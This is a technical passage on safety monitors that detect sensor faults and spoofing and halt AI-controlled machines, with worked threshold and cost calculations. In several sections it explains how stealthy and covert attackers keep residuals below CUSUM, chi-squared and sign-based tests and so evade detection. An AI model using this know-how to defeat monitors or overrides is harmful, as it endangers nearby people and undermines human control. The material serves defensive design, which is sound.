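Real noise also produces more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore sets its threshold from a percentile of recorded normal data. That works well for frequent alarms, but a week of recordings is too short to confirm a rate of one in 507 million readings. If the designer knows only the noise's standard deviation, the strongest guarantee is that at most one reading in 36 lies beyond 6σ, which could mean a false alarm every 3.6 seconds.

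When noise is correlated, a high residual tends to follow another high one. With a single-sample limit, these runs cluster the false alarms without changing the share of readings beyond the limit. But they make a CUSUM raise more false alarms, because it responds to runs of high residuals.

Model error has a similar effect and is harder to avoid. Suppose the vehicle climbs a ramp that rises 2 cm per metre, but the model is for a flat floor. Gravity reduces its acceleration by about 0.2 m/s², so each prediction adds an error of 0.02 m/s. The filter corrects part of the error each time, and the residual settles at about −0.056 m/s, or 1.1σ. The CUSUM with the 13σ threshold will then raise an alarm on almost every trip, after about 2.5 seconds and less than 4 m up the ramp. The designer can add the ramp to the model or raise the allowance b above 1.1σ, but a larger allowance also lets larger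 spoofed errors go undetected.

### Telling a bad sensor from a disobedient machine

The filter's corrections can hide a fault. If the encoder suddenly starts to read 0.05 m/s too high and stays there, the residual starts at 0.05 m/s but shrinks by 36% at each reading and is almost zero after a second. Designers therefore compare each sensor's reading with a prediction based only on the commands and the other sensors.

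Suppose the controller tells the stationary vehicle to accelerate to 1.5 m/s. Three sources report its speed: the encoder, the lidar, and an inertial sensor whose accelerations the software adds up. The inertial speed drifts but is usable for a few seconds. The table gives each source's residual against the speed the command should have produced.

| What has happened | Encoder | Lidar | Inertial |
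|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder is stuck at zero | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ice or a spoofer makes the lidar show no movement | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| The drive has jammed | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| The wheels are spinning on oil | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In the first two rows, one sensor's reading differs from the others, which indicates a sensor fault or spoofing. In the third, all three sensors show that the machine did not carry out its command, which indicates a mechanical failure. A vote among the sensors would not detect this failure because their readings match.

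Wheel slip is less obvious, because the encoder is outvoted two to one whether it is stuck or the wheels are spinning. The command separates the two cases, since spinning wheels turn as fast as commanded and a stuck encoder shows no rotation. The pattern still doesn't prove wheel slip, because an attacker who falsifies both the lidar and the inertial sensor reproduces the last row exactly.

The size of the disagreement matters too, because wheels slip a little in normal driving. *Improved Planetary Rover Inertial Navigation and Wheel Odometry Performance* (2019) describes a system that combines a statistical test on the residual with a slip ratio, 1 − v/(rω), where v is the speed from inertial navigation, r is the wheel's radius and ω is its rate of rotation. The system treats a ratio above 0.3 as significant. If the warehouse vehicle's wheels turn at the equivalent of 1.5 m/s, the ratio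 is 0.2 when v is 1.2 m/s, which is within the limit, and rises to 0.4 when v is 0.9 m/s, which exceeds it.

Once the software has identified a wrong reading, it can exclude that reading. *Monocular visual-inertial SLAM algorithm combined with wheel speed anomaly detection* (2020) reports a laboratory test in which a robot repeatedly lunged forwards and backwards to make its wheels slip. Its position estimate was about as accurate as one from a method that never uses wheel speed, which suggests that the software excluded the bad readings.

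The way a residual changes with speed can also help identify the type of fault. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) describes a faulty wheel-speed reading as a mixture of the true speed and a fixed value. An encoder that loses a fifth of its counts reads 0.3 m/s low at 1.5 m/s but only 0.1 m/s low at 0.5 m/s. An encoder frozen at 1.5 m/s shows no error at that speed but reads 1.0 m/s high at 0.5 m/s.

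Some designers extend the model so that slip no longer looks like a fault. *Fully Proprioceptive Slip-Velocity-Aware State Estimation for Mobile Robots* (2022) adds slip speed to the quantities the filter estimates. This should reduce false halts on wet patches, but the filter may also treat the disagreement caused by a spoofed reading as slip.

### How far a stealthy attack can go

If an attacker controls the encoder's reading and knows the model, the estimate and the thresholds, they can replace the reading, including its noise, and so choose the exact residual.

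A single-sample test raises no alarm for residuals up to its limit, h. With h set at 5σ, every reading can differ from the prediction by 0.25 m/s indefinitely without detection. The chi-squared test on one sensor similarly limits the undetected residual to σ√α.

Under a CUSUM that starts at zero, a constant residual r adds r − b to the total at each reading. After N readings the total is N(r − b), which must not exceed τ. The largest undetected residual is therefore

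r = b + τ/N

With b = 0.025 m/s and τ = 0.65 m/s, the attacker can sustain an error of 0.09 m/s for one second or 0.026 m/s for a minute. Over a long attack the limit is b, a tenth of what the 5σ limit allows for the same false-alarm rate. Raising τ to reduce false halts allows a larger brief burst but barely increases the error an attacker can sustain over a long attack.

Murguia and Ruths derive the corresponding result for several sensors. The worst-case bound on the estimate's error is √(α/b) times larger with the chi-squared test than with their CUSUM. For two sensors, this ratio is about 1.5 when 10% of healthy readings raise an alarm and about 2.1 when 1% do. A machine that halts at every alarm needs far fewer false alarms, which requires a larger α and so increases the CUSUM's advantage. They also point out that the attacker would have to know the CUSUM's current total, which the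 system never transmits.

As the interval between readings shrinks towards zero, the chi-squared test's score stops responding to a steady drift, but a test based on the likelihood of the whole sequence still responds, according to *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026).

Residuals as small as 0.025 m/s can add up to a large error, because each prediction starts from an estimate that earlier false readings have already shifted. Suppose the attacker keeps every encoder reading 0.025 m/s below the prediction. At each reading the filter lowers its estimate by 0.36 × 0.025 = 0.009 m/s, and the controller speeds the vehicle up to compensate. After ten seconds the vehicle is travelling at 2.4 m/s while the estimate is still 1.5 m/s. If the only test were the 5σ limit, the attacker could cause the same error in one second.

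Murguia and Ruths show that such an error stays bounded if the machine settles by itself after a disturbance, and may grow without limit otherwise. In a model where rolling resistance slows the vehicle, the speed error would level off, but the position error would not. If the vehicle works out its position by adding up its speed, a speed error of only 0.025 m/s will put it 1.5 m out after a minute, unless something else corrects it.

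*Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) simulates the same mechanism in a chemical reactor. The attacker lowers the reported liquid level a little more each hour, and the controller responds by adding liquid. The reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins, and the chi-squared test raises no alarm before the level passes its safety limit.

The attack on the vehicle works only if no other sensor contradicts the encoder. After about three seconds, the lidar-derived speed would differ from the encoder's by 0.25 m/s, the limit in the earlier pairwise check. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, give a similar example of an electric motor whose torque has a known maximum at each speed. An attacker who falsifies only the speed may produce an impossible combination of speed and torque, and so has to falsify the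 torque as well. Cross-checks therefore make an attack harder even where they cannot prevent it.

No test on residuals can detect an attacker who controls both the commands and all the readings and has a perfect model of the machine. The attacker could, for example, add 0.5 m/s to the commanded speed and subtract the effect from every reading, leaving the residuals the same as in normal driving. Anand and colleagues call this a covert attack and note that it is provably undetectable.

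An attacker with an imperfect model leaves a trace, but *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) shows that noise can hide the trace if the model's error is small. If the attacker's model of the vehicle is off by 5%, the trace is about 0.025 m/s, which is just within the CUSUM's allowance. An enforcement layer needs at least one reading that reaches it by a route the attacker does not control.

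### Testing whether the residuals are random

Residuals that stay at −0.025 m/s are small enough to pass, but they are suspiciously regular, because half of all healthy residuals should be larger than 0.034 m/s in magnitude. Twenty residuals in a row below that size would occur by chance only about once in two and a half days of driving, but the attack produces them in two seconds.

*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) builds a more flexible test, CUSIGN, on this idea. CUSIGN uses only whether each score z is above or below a reference value, usually the median. One total rises by 1 for every score above the reference and falls by 1, though never below zero, for every score below it. A second total does the reverse. Whenever a total reaches a set number, the detector records an event and resets that total.

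If the set number is 2, noise from a healthy sensor produces an event in each total at one reading in six, on average. The detector estimates the current rate over roughly the last 100 readings and reports an attack when the estimate leaves the range 0.099 to 0.235. The attack on the warehouse vehicle would produce an event at every second reading, so the estimate would leave the range after about 23 readings. In simulations of a small ground vehicle, CUSIGN detected two attacks on the speed sensor that a CUSUM missed, one constant and one alternating.

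Because the test ignores size, it cannot replace the CUSUM, and Bonczek and Bezzo use the two together. An attacker who adapts can still evade both. Suppose the false residuals vary irregularly between −0.01 and −0.04 m/s. Half are then above the median in size and half below, which is the even split that CUSIGN checks for, but their average is still −0.025 m/s. The vehicle gains speed just as fast as before. Also testing the direction of the residuals would catch this version, but the attacker could respond by mixing in some small positive ones.

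In *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bonczek and Bezzo (2021) simulate an attack that passes the chi-squared, CUSUM and CUSIGN tests, and they catch it with a new test on how z changes from one reading to the next. They then work out what an attacker would have to do to evade that test too. Each additional test still reduces what the attacker can achieve. If the false residuals had to match healthy noise in every respect, they would average zero, and the attacker could no longer push the estimate steadily in one direction.

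The same work separates zero-alarm attacks, which never cross the threshold, from hidden attacks, which cross it as often as healthy noise does. The tests in the simulation raise alarms at 20% of healthy readings, so a zero-alarm attack would look suspicious within a few seconds. A threshold that halts the machine has to be set much higher, and when a test normally raises one false alarm in two days, a few seconds without an alarm are not evidence of an attack. To detect zero-alarm attacks by their silence, a designer has to add a second, more sensitive threshold whose crossings the software counts without halting the machine.

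False halts are a problem for CUSIGN as well. A healthy machine's estimated rate lies outside the range about 0.3% of the time, or roughly ten seconds in every hour, so the range would have to be much wider before the test could be used to trigger a halt. The ramp also causes false alarms. If the climb lasts ten seconds, about 70% of the scores are above the median, and the event rate rises to about 0.29 with no attacker.

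Another response is to add a small random signal, or watermark, to the commands and check that the readings respond to it. Azzam and colleagues warn that this makes control less precise, which may be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. They instead propose an early warning based on how near the machine could be to an unsafe state if an undetected attack were under way. The warehouse vehicle might respond to such a warning by slowing down near people, which disrupts work less than a halt.

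### Learned predictors

Equations for a flexing robot arm or a tyre on worn concrete are longer than those for a vehicle on a flat floor. A learned predictor replaces or supplements the equations with a statistical model fitted to recordings of normal operation.

*ViSTR-GP* (2025) describes a method for industrial robots that compares joint positions estimated from camera images with those the joints' own sensors report. A model learns how far the two normally differ at each moment of the work cycle and how much that difference varies. The permitted band around the normal difference can therefore be narrow while the robot moves steadily and wider during movements that are hard to predict. A version with a constant band detected subtle attacks less well, because its band had to be wide enough for the whole cycle.

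That precision depends on the machine continuing to work as it did during the recordings. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's predictor was trained on dry floors and half-full pallets. When the operator switches to full pallets, the vehicle will brake more gently than predicted, and the residuals will shift as they did on the ramp. With an equation-based model, an engineer can change the mass and recalculate. A learned model may have no such number, so the operator needs new recordings. *ViSTR-GP*'s narrow bands suit a robot that repeats one cycle but would be riskier on a vehicle whose load and floor change daily.

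Equation-based models also need fitting to the particular machine. *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots* (2026) notes that parameters measured on robots whose wheels touch the ground differently cannot be transferred directly to the two-wheel-drive robot it studies. But the equations guarantee that speed and position stay consistent with each other, whereas a predictor that learns only from data may not. Azzam and colleagues report that data-driven detectors have missed some attacks for this reason.

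Continuous retraining would keep a learned predictor up to date with worn tyres and new loads. But an attacker could exploit it by adding a slowly growing offset to the readings, which the predictor would learn as normal. An operator can prevent this by retraining only on recordings that someone has checked against an independent measurement, such as timed runs between two marks on the floor. Until the retrained predictor is ready, the operator has to widen the enforcement layer's limits or accept more false halts.

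## Calculating where the halt threshold should lie

Widening the enforcement layer's limits reduces false halts but increases missed detections. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error causes and how often real danger occurs.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability, given the readings so far, that continuing is unsafe. A halt that turns out to be needless costs C_halt, and continuing into real danger costs C_miss. On average, halting then costs (1 − p) × C_halt and continuing costs p × C_miss. Halting is cheaper when

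p > C_halt / (C_halt + C_miss)

(A correct halt also costs working time, so C_miss is the harm from continuing minus the cost of that halt.)

If a false halt costs $200 and a miss costs $10,000, the machine should halt once p exceeds about 2%. If a miss costs $100,000, it should halt at 0.2%. A machine that follows the rule will therefore often halt when it would probably be safe to keep running.

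C_halt must include the cost of accidents that halting causes. Suppose one false halt in 10,000 topples a load onto someone, at a cost of $1 million. That adds $100 to the average cost of a false halt and raises the first threshold from 2% to 2.9%. If halting does as much harm as continuing into danger, as it might for a drone that cuts its motors over a crowd, the threshold is 50%.

### Why most halts may be false

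The following figures are invented. A fleet of warehouse vehicles runs for 10,000 vehicle-hours a day and has one failure a day that makes it unsafe for the affected vehicle to continue. Detector A detects 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm every 500 vehicle-hours, or 20 a day across the fleet. Detector B detects 80% and raises a false alarm every 5,000 vehicle-hours, or two a day. Every alarm halts a vehicle, and each false halt costs $200.

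| | No detector | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False halts a day | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Justified halts a day | 0 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Share of halts that are justified | – | 4.5% | 29% |
| Daily cost at $10,000 a miss | $10,000 | $4,500 | $2,400 |
| Daily cost at $100,000 a miss | $100,000 | $9,000 | $20,400 |

Fewer than 5% of the halts under A are justified, even though A raises a false alarm on only one reading in 18 million. Real failures are so rare that, at ten readings a second, false alarms still outnumber them by about 20 to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

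Detector A prevents 0.15 more misses a day than detector B but causes 18 more false halts a day, which cost $3,600 in total. A is therefore the better choice if a miss costs more than $3,600 / 0.15 = $24,000.

An operator should judge a limit by the extra halts it causes, because the average over all halts includes many that any sensible limit would trigger. Suppose B is the same detector as A with its limit set higher. A's lower limit adds 18.15 halts a day, of which 0.15, or 0.8%, are justified. At $10,000 a miss, the threshold under the expected-cost rule is 2%, so the extra halts aren't worth their cost, even though 4.5% of all A's halts are justified. At $100,000 a miss, the threshold is 0.2%, and the extra halts are worth their cost.

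The failure rate also determines how strong the evidence for a halt must be. At one failure per 10,000 hours, the chance that a vehicle has developed a fault in the last three seconds is about one in 12 million. To raise that chance to 2%, the readings must be about 240,000 times as probable with a fault as without one. If a miss costs $100,000, a ratio of 24,000 is enough.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, applied the same kind of calculation to simulated robot arms controlled by AI models. An alarm stopped the arm and restarted its task. The share of successful attempts that a monitor can afford to interrupt is

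F / (1 − F) × (saving per failure) / (cost of a needless stop)

where F is the share of attempts that fail. For one of the AI models F was 13.7%, so the first factor is 0.159. Measured in units of one reset, the monitor saved 0.079 per failure by ending hopeless attempts early, while a needless stop cost about 1.24. The break-even rate was therefore about 1%. The monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, actually interrupted 7.25% of successful attempts, so running it cost more than having no monitor. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failing attempt at the start could have afforded only 2.0–3.3%, depending on the AI model and on which successful attempts it interrupted.

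When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues instead chose each alarm limit to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the final test. That result depends on the cost of a missed failure, and every failure in the simulations was a time-out that wasted time but injured no one. With deliberately weakened AI models, which failed more often, one monitor did reduce costs in three of six tests.

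### When the inputs are wrong

Few operators could say whether a miss costs $10,000 or $100,000, particularly if it might injure someone. But to choose between A and B, they only need to know whether it costs more than $24,000. An operator who counts only the company's own losses may wrongly conclude that a miss costs less than that.

The failure rate matters as much as the cost of a miss, because the calculation multiplies them. If the fleet has one failure every ten days and a miss costs $100,000, A costs $4,500 a day and B $2,400, the same as when failures are daily and a miss costs $10,000. Failure rates are hard to measure. After ten recorded failures, an operator can be reasonably confident only that the true rate lies between about half and nearly twice the recorded one. The record also leaves out missed failures that did no harm.

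False-alarm rates can be wrong too if the noise is not Gaussian. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) therefore sets a higher threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit for any noise with the same basic statistics, but it also lets a stealthy attacker do more without raising an alarm.

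Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, limit false alarms without a noise model. Their monitor checks a learned danger score that should not rise, on average, while the machine behaves as expected. After each reading, it multiplies a running total by a factor that averages at most 1 as long as this holds. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α (100 for an α of 1%), which keeps the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run to at most α.

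If each vehicle-hour in the fleet were a separate run, α = 1% would allow up to 100 false alarms a day. Matching B's two a day would require α = 0.02%. An alarm from this monitor means only that the danger score no longer fits the machine, not that the machine is about to do harm.

Attackers choose when to strike, so attacks don't occur at a fixed rate. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) therefore assumes that the attacker knows the threshold and starts at the most damaging moment. The chosen threshold minimises the cost of false alarms plus the damage done before detection. This protects against the worst timing, but it counts one attack as certain. An operator who expects an attack once in ten years would have to reduce the damage term accordingly, which again requires guessing a probability.

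### How much time a higher threshold costs

The fleet example treats each failure as either detected or missed. In practice, a persistent fault usually triggers an alarm eventually, and a higher threshold delays it. Quickest detection theory shows how short that delay can be for a given rate of false alarms.

Page proposed the CUSUM test in 1954. In 1971 Lorden derived a limit on how quickly any test can respond as false alarms become rare, and showed that the CUSUM comes close to it. Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of any test with the same mean time between false alarms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give the resulting approximation:

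delay ≈ ln(samples between false alarms) / information per sample

The information per sample (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how strongly a faulty reading indicates a fault, on average. If the noise is Gaussian and the fault shifts the mean reading by d standard deviations, it is d²/2.

Suppose a fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation, so each sample provides 0.5 units of information. At ten samples a second, one false alarm an hour means 36,000 samples between false alarms. The natural logarithm of 36,000 is 10.5, and dividing it by 0.5 gives a detection delay of 21 samples, or 2.1 seconds. One false alarm a year means 315 million samples between false alarms and a delay of 3.9 seconds. Making false alarms almost 9,000 times rarer therefore less than doubles the delay.

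Small faults take far longer to detect. A shift one-tenth as large provides one-hundredth of the information, so the delays increase to about 210 and 390 seconds.

The logarithm also makes errors in the inputs less serious. If the operator underestimates the cost of a miss by a factor of ten, the evidence threshold is too high by ln(10) = 2.3. That delays the alarm by about half a second for the larger shift and 46 seconds for the smaller one.

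These delays apply when the designer knows the size of the shift and has tuned the CUSUM to it by setting the allowance to half the shift. The CUSUM described earlier, with an allowance of 0.5σ and a threshold of 13σ, suits a 1σ shift. By a standard approximation, it would take about seven hours to detect a 0.1σ shift, while a CUSUM tuned to that size, with a similar rate of false alarms, would take about five minutes. If both tests run and each is allowed half the permitted false alarms, the delay in detecting the 1σ shift grows by only about 0.14 seconds.

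Lorden's approach doesn't use a failure rate. According to *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026), Shiryaev had already solved a version in 1963 that assigns a probability to each possible starting time. Shiryaev's version gives the p in the expected-cost rule directly, but only if the designer has a credible failure rate.

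An attacker who knows the permitted rate of false alarms can make detection delay grow faster than the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues study an attacker who makes false readings more like healthy ones as the permitted rate falls. If the difference between false and healthy readings shrinks fast enough, the delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms. Making false alarms 9,000 times rarer could then make detection thousands of times slower.

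### The time available before harm

A halt prevents harm only if

detection delay + stopping time < time before harm

Suppose a blinded lidar fails to show a person 3 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 1.5 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 0.56 m to stop. It covers the other 2.44 m in 1.6 seconds, so the enforcement layer has that long to detect the fault. The layer can detect a missing scan well within that time, but a test that needs 2.1 seconds of evidence is too slow.

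Smaller errors take longer to cause harm, but the detection delay grows faster than the time available to stop. Suppose the vehicle calculates its position by adding up its encoder speed over time and has 0.5 m of clearance from a rack. The residual's standard deviation is 0.05 m/s, as before, and nothing else corrects the position. A speed error of 0.05 m/s uses up the clearance in 10 seconds, so even the threshold that gives one false alarm a year leaves time to stop. An error of 0.005 m/s uses up the clearance in 100 seconds, but the alarm takes at least 210 seconds to trigger.

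With a threshold that allows one false alarm an hour, the enforcement layer acts too late on errors below about 0.01 m/s. Allowing only one a year raises that limit to about 0.02 m/s. Lowering the threshold does little about such small errors, but an occasional independent position fix, such as one from a marker on the floor, removes the accumulated error before it becomes dangerous.

An average delay also doesn't show how long the slowest detections take. When the average is 2.1 seconds, about one detection in 20 takes nearly four seconds or longer. *OT-DETECT* (2026) addresses this by setting a maximum probability of failing to detect an attack within a chosen time. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the time needed to meet that limit.

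In *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeatedly calculate the time left to detect an attack as the machine runs. Their software works out every state the machine could reach from its last trusted state estimate under any permitted command. The detection deadline is the last moment before any of those states is unsafe. The detector averages residuals over a window no longer than the time left before this deadline, so it responds faster near danger and raises fewer false alarms elsewhere. When the window shrinks, the detector rechecks older readings that would otherwise drop out without a final decision.

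Xu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* that a deadline that covers only detection may leave no time to stop. They instead calculate whether the machine could still return to a safe state after an alarm. Their system keeps the threshold as high as it can while preserving that ability for a set number of future steps. They also criticise Zhang and colleagues for trusting readings that have left the window, since a stealthy attack may already have corrupted them.

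The deadline also depends on the response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared a short scripted recovery, in which the robot arm pauses, may put down what it holds, and backs away, with simply letting the arm carry on. In 13 failing attempts that either response could still rescue at some point, the last point at which rescue was possible came a median of 40 steps later with the recovery, in attempts that lasted 220 steps.

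### Waiting for confirmation

Many designers, like Park and colleagues, wait for several suspicious readings before raising an alarm. With the 3σ limit and independent Gaussian noise, requiring two readings in a row extends the time between false alarms from 37 seconds to 3.8 hours, and requiring three extends it to 59 days. If a fault is large enough to exceed the limit every time, the third reading comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and the warehouse vehicle travels 30 cm in that time.

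The delay is longer for moderate faults. A 3σ shift puts only about half the readings over the limit, so getting three in a row takes about 14 readings on average, or 1.4 seconds. An attacker can evade the rule by falsifying two readings and leaving the third alone. Confirmation also does not prevent false halts from a half-second wheel slip, because all the readings during the slip may exceed the limit.

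*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) reports tests on a small robot with a wheel encoder, a lidar and an indoor positioning system. The detector required two positive results in a row for a sensor attack and three out of six for an attack on the wheels, so that bumps and uneven ground would not trigger it. It detected sensor attacks after 0.35 seconds on average and wheel attacks after 0.61 seconds. The robot moved at about 0.05 m/s, so it travelled less than 2 cm before detecting a typical sensor attack. At 1.5 m/s, it would travel more than half a metre in the same time.

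About 0.9% of the robot's checks gave a false positive. A real machine with a hundredth of that rate, running ten checks a second, would still raise a false alarm about every 20 minutes. Longer windows would reduce false alarms, but *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) warns that they slow the test and can let through an attack that does immediate harm.

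### Changing the threshold with the situation

A fixed threshold is a compromise between situations with very different costs. If a miss costs $100,000 when the vehicle is near people but $2,000 in an empty, fenced aisle, the expected-cost rule sets the threshold at 0.2% near people and 9% in the aisle. Halting in the aisle therefore requires evidence 50 times as strong, which takes only about 0.8 seconds longer to collect for a 1σ shift.

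Ghafouri and colleagues tested a varying threshold on a simulated water network, where an attack does more damage when demand is high. The best fixed threshold gave a total loss of 181.86 in the model's units, including 99 from the worst-timed attack. A threshold that became stricter around midday reduced the total to 138.88 and the attack damage to 39. Other losses, including those from changing the threshold, rose from about 83 to 100. The exact reduction would not apply to a vehicle, because the simulated detector was crude and, with the fixed threshold, raised a false alarm in about 43% of hours.

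Varying the threshold gives an attacker another target. If the enforcement layer relaxes its limits at low speed, an attacker can relax them at high speed by making an encoder read too low. The layer should therefore use the highest speed that any of its sensors reports. Similarly, it should treat an aisle as empty only if a sensor whose readings are not currently in doubt confirms this.

### Slowing down before halting

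A slow-down costs less than a halt, so it makes sense at a lower probability of danger. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s cuts the vehicle's kinetic energy to a ninth and its braking distance from 56 cm to 6 cm. It also gives the detector three times as long to collect evidence before the vehicle reaches a given obstacle.

In the invented fleet, suppose that A's limit triggers a slow-down costing $5 and B's higher limit triggers a halt. Suppose also that a miss at low speed costs a tenth as much. Each day, at $100,000 for a miss at full speed, the fleet then pays:

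- about $100 for 21 slow-downs;
- $400 for two false halts;
- $1,500 for the 0.15 failures that slow the vehicle without halting it;
- $5,000 for the 0.05 failures that neither limit detects.

The total for two stages is about $7,000, compared with $9,000 for A alone and $20,400 for B alone. If a miss costs $10,000, the total is about $1,200, compared with $4,500 for A and $2,400 for B. Two stages are cheaper in both cases, so the operator no longer needs to know whether a miss costs more or less than $24,000.

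In the robot-arm simulations, replacing the stop and restart with the scripted recovery reduced the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But in the main tests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues still found no monitor clearly better than never intervening. A gentler response makes false alarms less disruptive, but it cannot make a monitor worthwhile if its alarms come too late or are nearly all false.

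Slowing down also depends on knowing the speed. If an encoder reads 1 m/s too low, a controller set to hold 0.5 m/s will keep the vehicle at 1.5 m/s. When the speed reading is in doubt, the enforcement layer has to limit the motors directly or go straight to a halt.

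## What engineering standards require of the halt

An alarm does not stop a machine by itself. Suppose the warehouse vehicle is travelling at 1.5 m/s when its lidar and encoder begin to disagree. Getting it safely to a standstill and back to work takes six steps:

1. Detection. The disagreement crosses its limit after, say, half a second. The vehicle has covered 75 cm.
2. Decision. The enforcement layer chooses a response and overrides the AI. At ten cycles a second, this takes up to 0.1 seconds, or 15 cm.
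3. Control or removal of power. The motors brake at 2 m/s², which takes 0.75 seconds and 56 cm.
4. Holding. A brake keeps the vehicle in place, even on a ramp with a flat battery.
5. Diagnosis. A technician finds out whether ice, a broken encoder or an attacker caused the disagreement.
6. Authorised restart. Someone with permission to do so releases the vehicle.

The vehicle travels almost 1.5 m before it stops, and braking accounts for only about 40% of that.

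### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers often organise detection and decision using the Simplex pattern, which dates from the 1990s. A complex, high-performance controller, here the AI, normally runs the machine. A safety monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to a simpler, trusted controller when danger is near. Engineers have to show that the monitor switches while the trusted controller can still rescue the machine, but they don't have to prove that the AI itself is safe.

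ASTM F3269, a voluntary practice for aircraft, describes a similar arrangement called runtime assurance. It can have several trusted back-ups, called recovery control functions, such as one that makes the aircraft climb away from terrain and another that lands it. The 2021 edition also includes an input manager, which checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it.

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an AI controller and a trusted controller on one chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software, divides the computer into isolated virtual machines, or domains. The AI runs in a domain with Internet access. The trusted domain, which has no Internet access, reads the lidar, runs the monitor and the trusted controller, and is the only one that can command the motors. The AI reads distances from a memory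 buffer that it cannot write to, and it sends its commands through a second buffer that the trusted domain checks.

The researchers tested the design on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. The trusted controller limits the rover to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s closer in, and stops it in the innermost zone. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the controller triggered a stop within one lidar cycle (0.1 seconds). In another run, they doubled the AI's speed commands to imitate an attack on the AI's domain. The trusted controller slowed the rover where the walls were close, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

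Nesti and colleagues kept the zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. They considered this safe partly because the AI never commands more than 1 m/s. But that limit is part of the AI, the untrusted component, and the simulated attacker doubled it. A safe design must size its zones for the highest speed that the trusted controller allows.

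### A monitor that shares the spoofed sensor

Isolation protects the monitor's software but not its inputs. The rover's monitor reads only the lidar. If a spoofer removes a person from the scan, the corridor looks empty to both the AI and the monitor, and nothing triggers the trusted controller to slow the rover. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a missed obstacle would typically mean spoofing or a malfunction. They recommend a separate module to detect sensor faults but did not study one. They recorded no missed obstacles or false stops, but their experiments attacked the AI's output, not the lidar.

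Comparing the lidar-derived speed with the wheel encoder's would catch a frozen scan, but it would miss an attacker who removes one person from the scan and leaves the walls unchanged, because the lidar-derived speed would stay the same. The monitor therefore needs another way to detect obstacles, such as radar or ultrasound. At low speed, a bumper that cuts motor power on contact can serve as a last resort.

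Kurshan and colleagues propose that their guard layer run back-up AI models, called shadow models, on redundant sensors, so that the check has its own sensor data. During an attack, the shadow models can take over decisions and the system can switch sensors. However, shadow models that keep learning are much harder to verify than a controller that only limits speed.

### If the monitor itself fails

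A monitor that has crashed cannot raise an alarm, so designers have it send a regular pulse while it is working. A separate timer, called a watchdog, cuts the power if the pulse stops. Spring-applied brakes work on the same principle. They need power to stay open, so they engage when it is cut.

A watchdog does not detect a monitor that keeps running but produces wrong outputs. Designers guard against this with two channels that check each other. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts such designs into categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, and in category 4, neither may an accumulation of undetected faults. The standard also grades each safety function by performance level, from a to e. Level d, for example, covers rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million.

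Two virtual machines on one chip share a power supply and a hypervisor, so one failure can disable the AI and the monitor together. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (de Niz, 2022) argues that designers must protect an enforcer from failures and attacks. The slides describe a hypervisor with verified memory protection and timing guarantees for the enforcer. A watchdog outside the chip adds protection if the chip fails.

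Halting at every internal fault increases false halts. Ye shows that if detected dangerous failures also trigger a halt, their rate must be added to the rate of spurious signals. For example, if a sensor gives 0.1 spurious signals a year and its self-tests detect 0.05 dangerous failures a year, a single-sensor system halts needlessly 0.15 times a year instead of 0.1.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

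| Stop category | What happens to the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system removes it immediately | A slow conveyor loses power, and friction stops it |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and then lose power | The warehouse vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², and a relay then disconnects its motors |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and stay powered | A robot arm holds a heavy part still while a worker is within reach |

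An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 is the simplest and needs no sensor, but it can be the roughest. If the warehouse vehicle's spring brakes close at full force, a tall load may topple.

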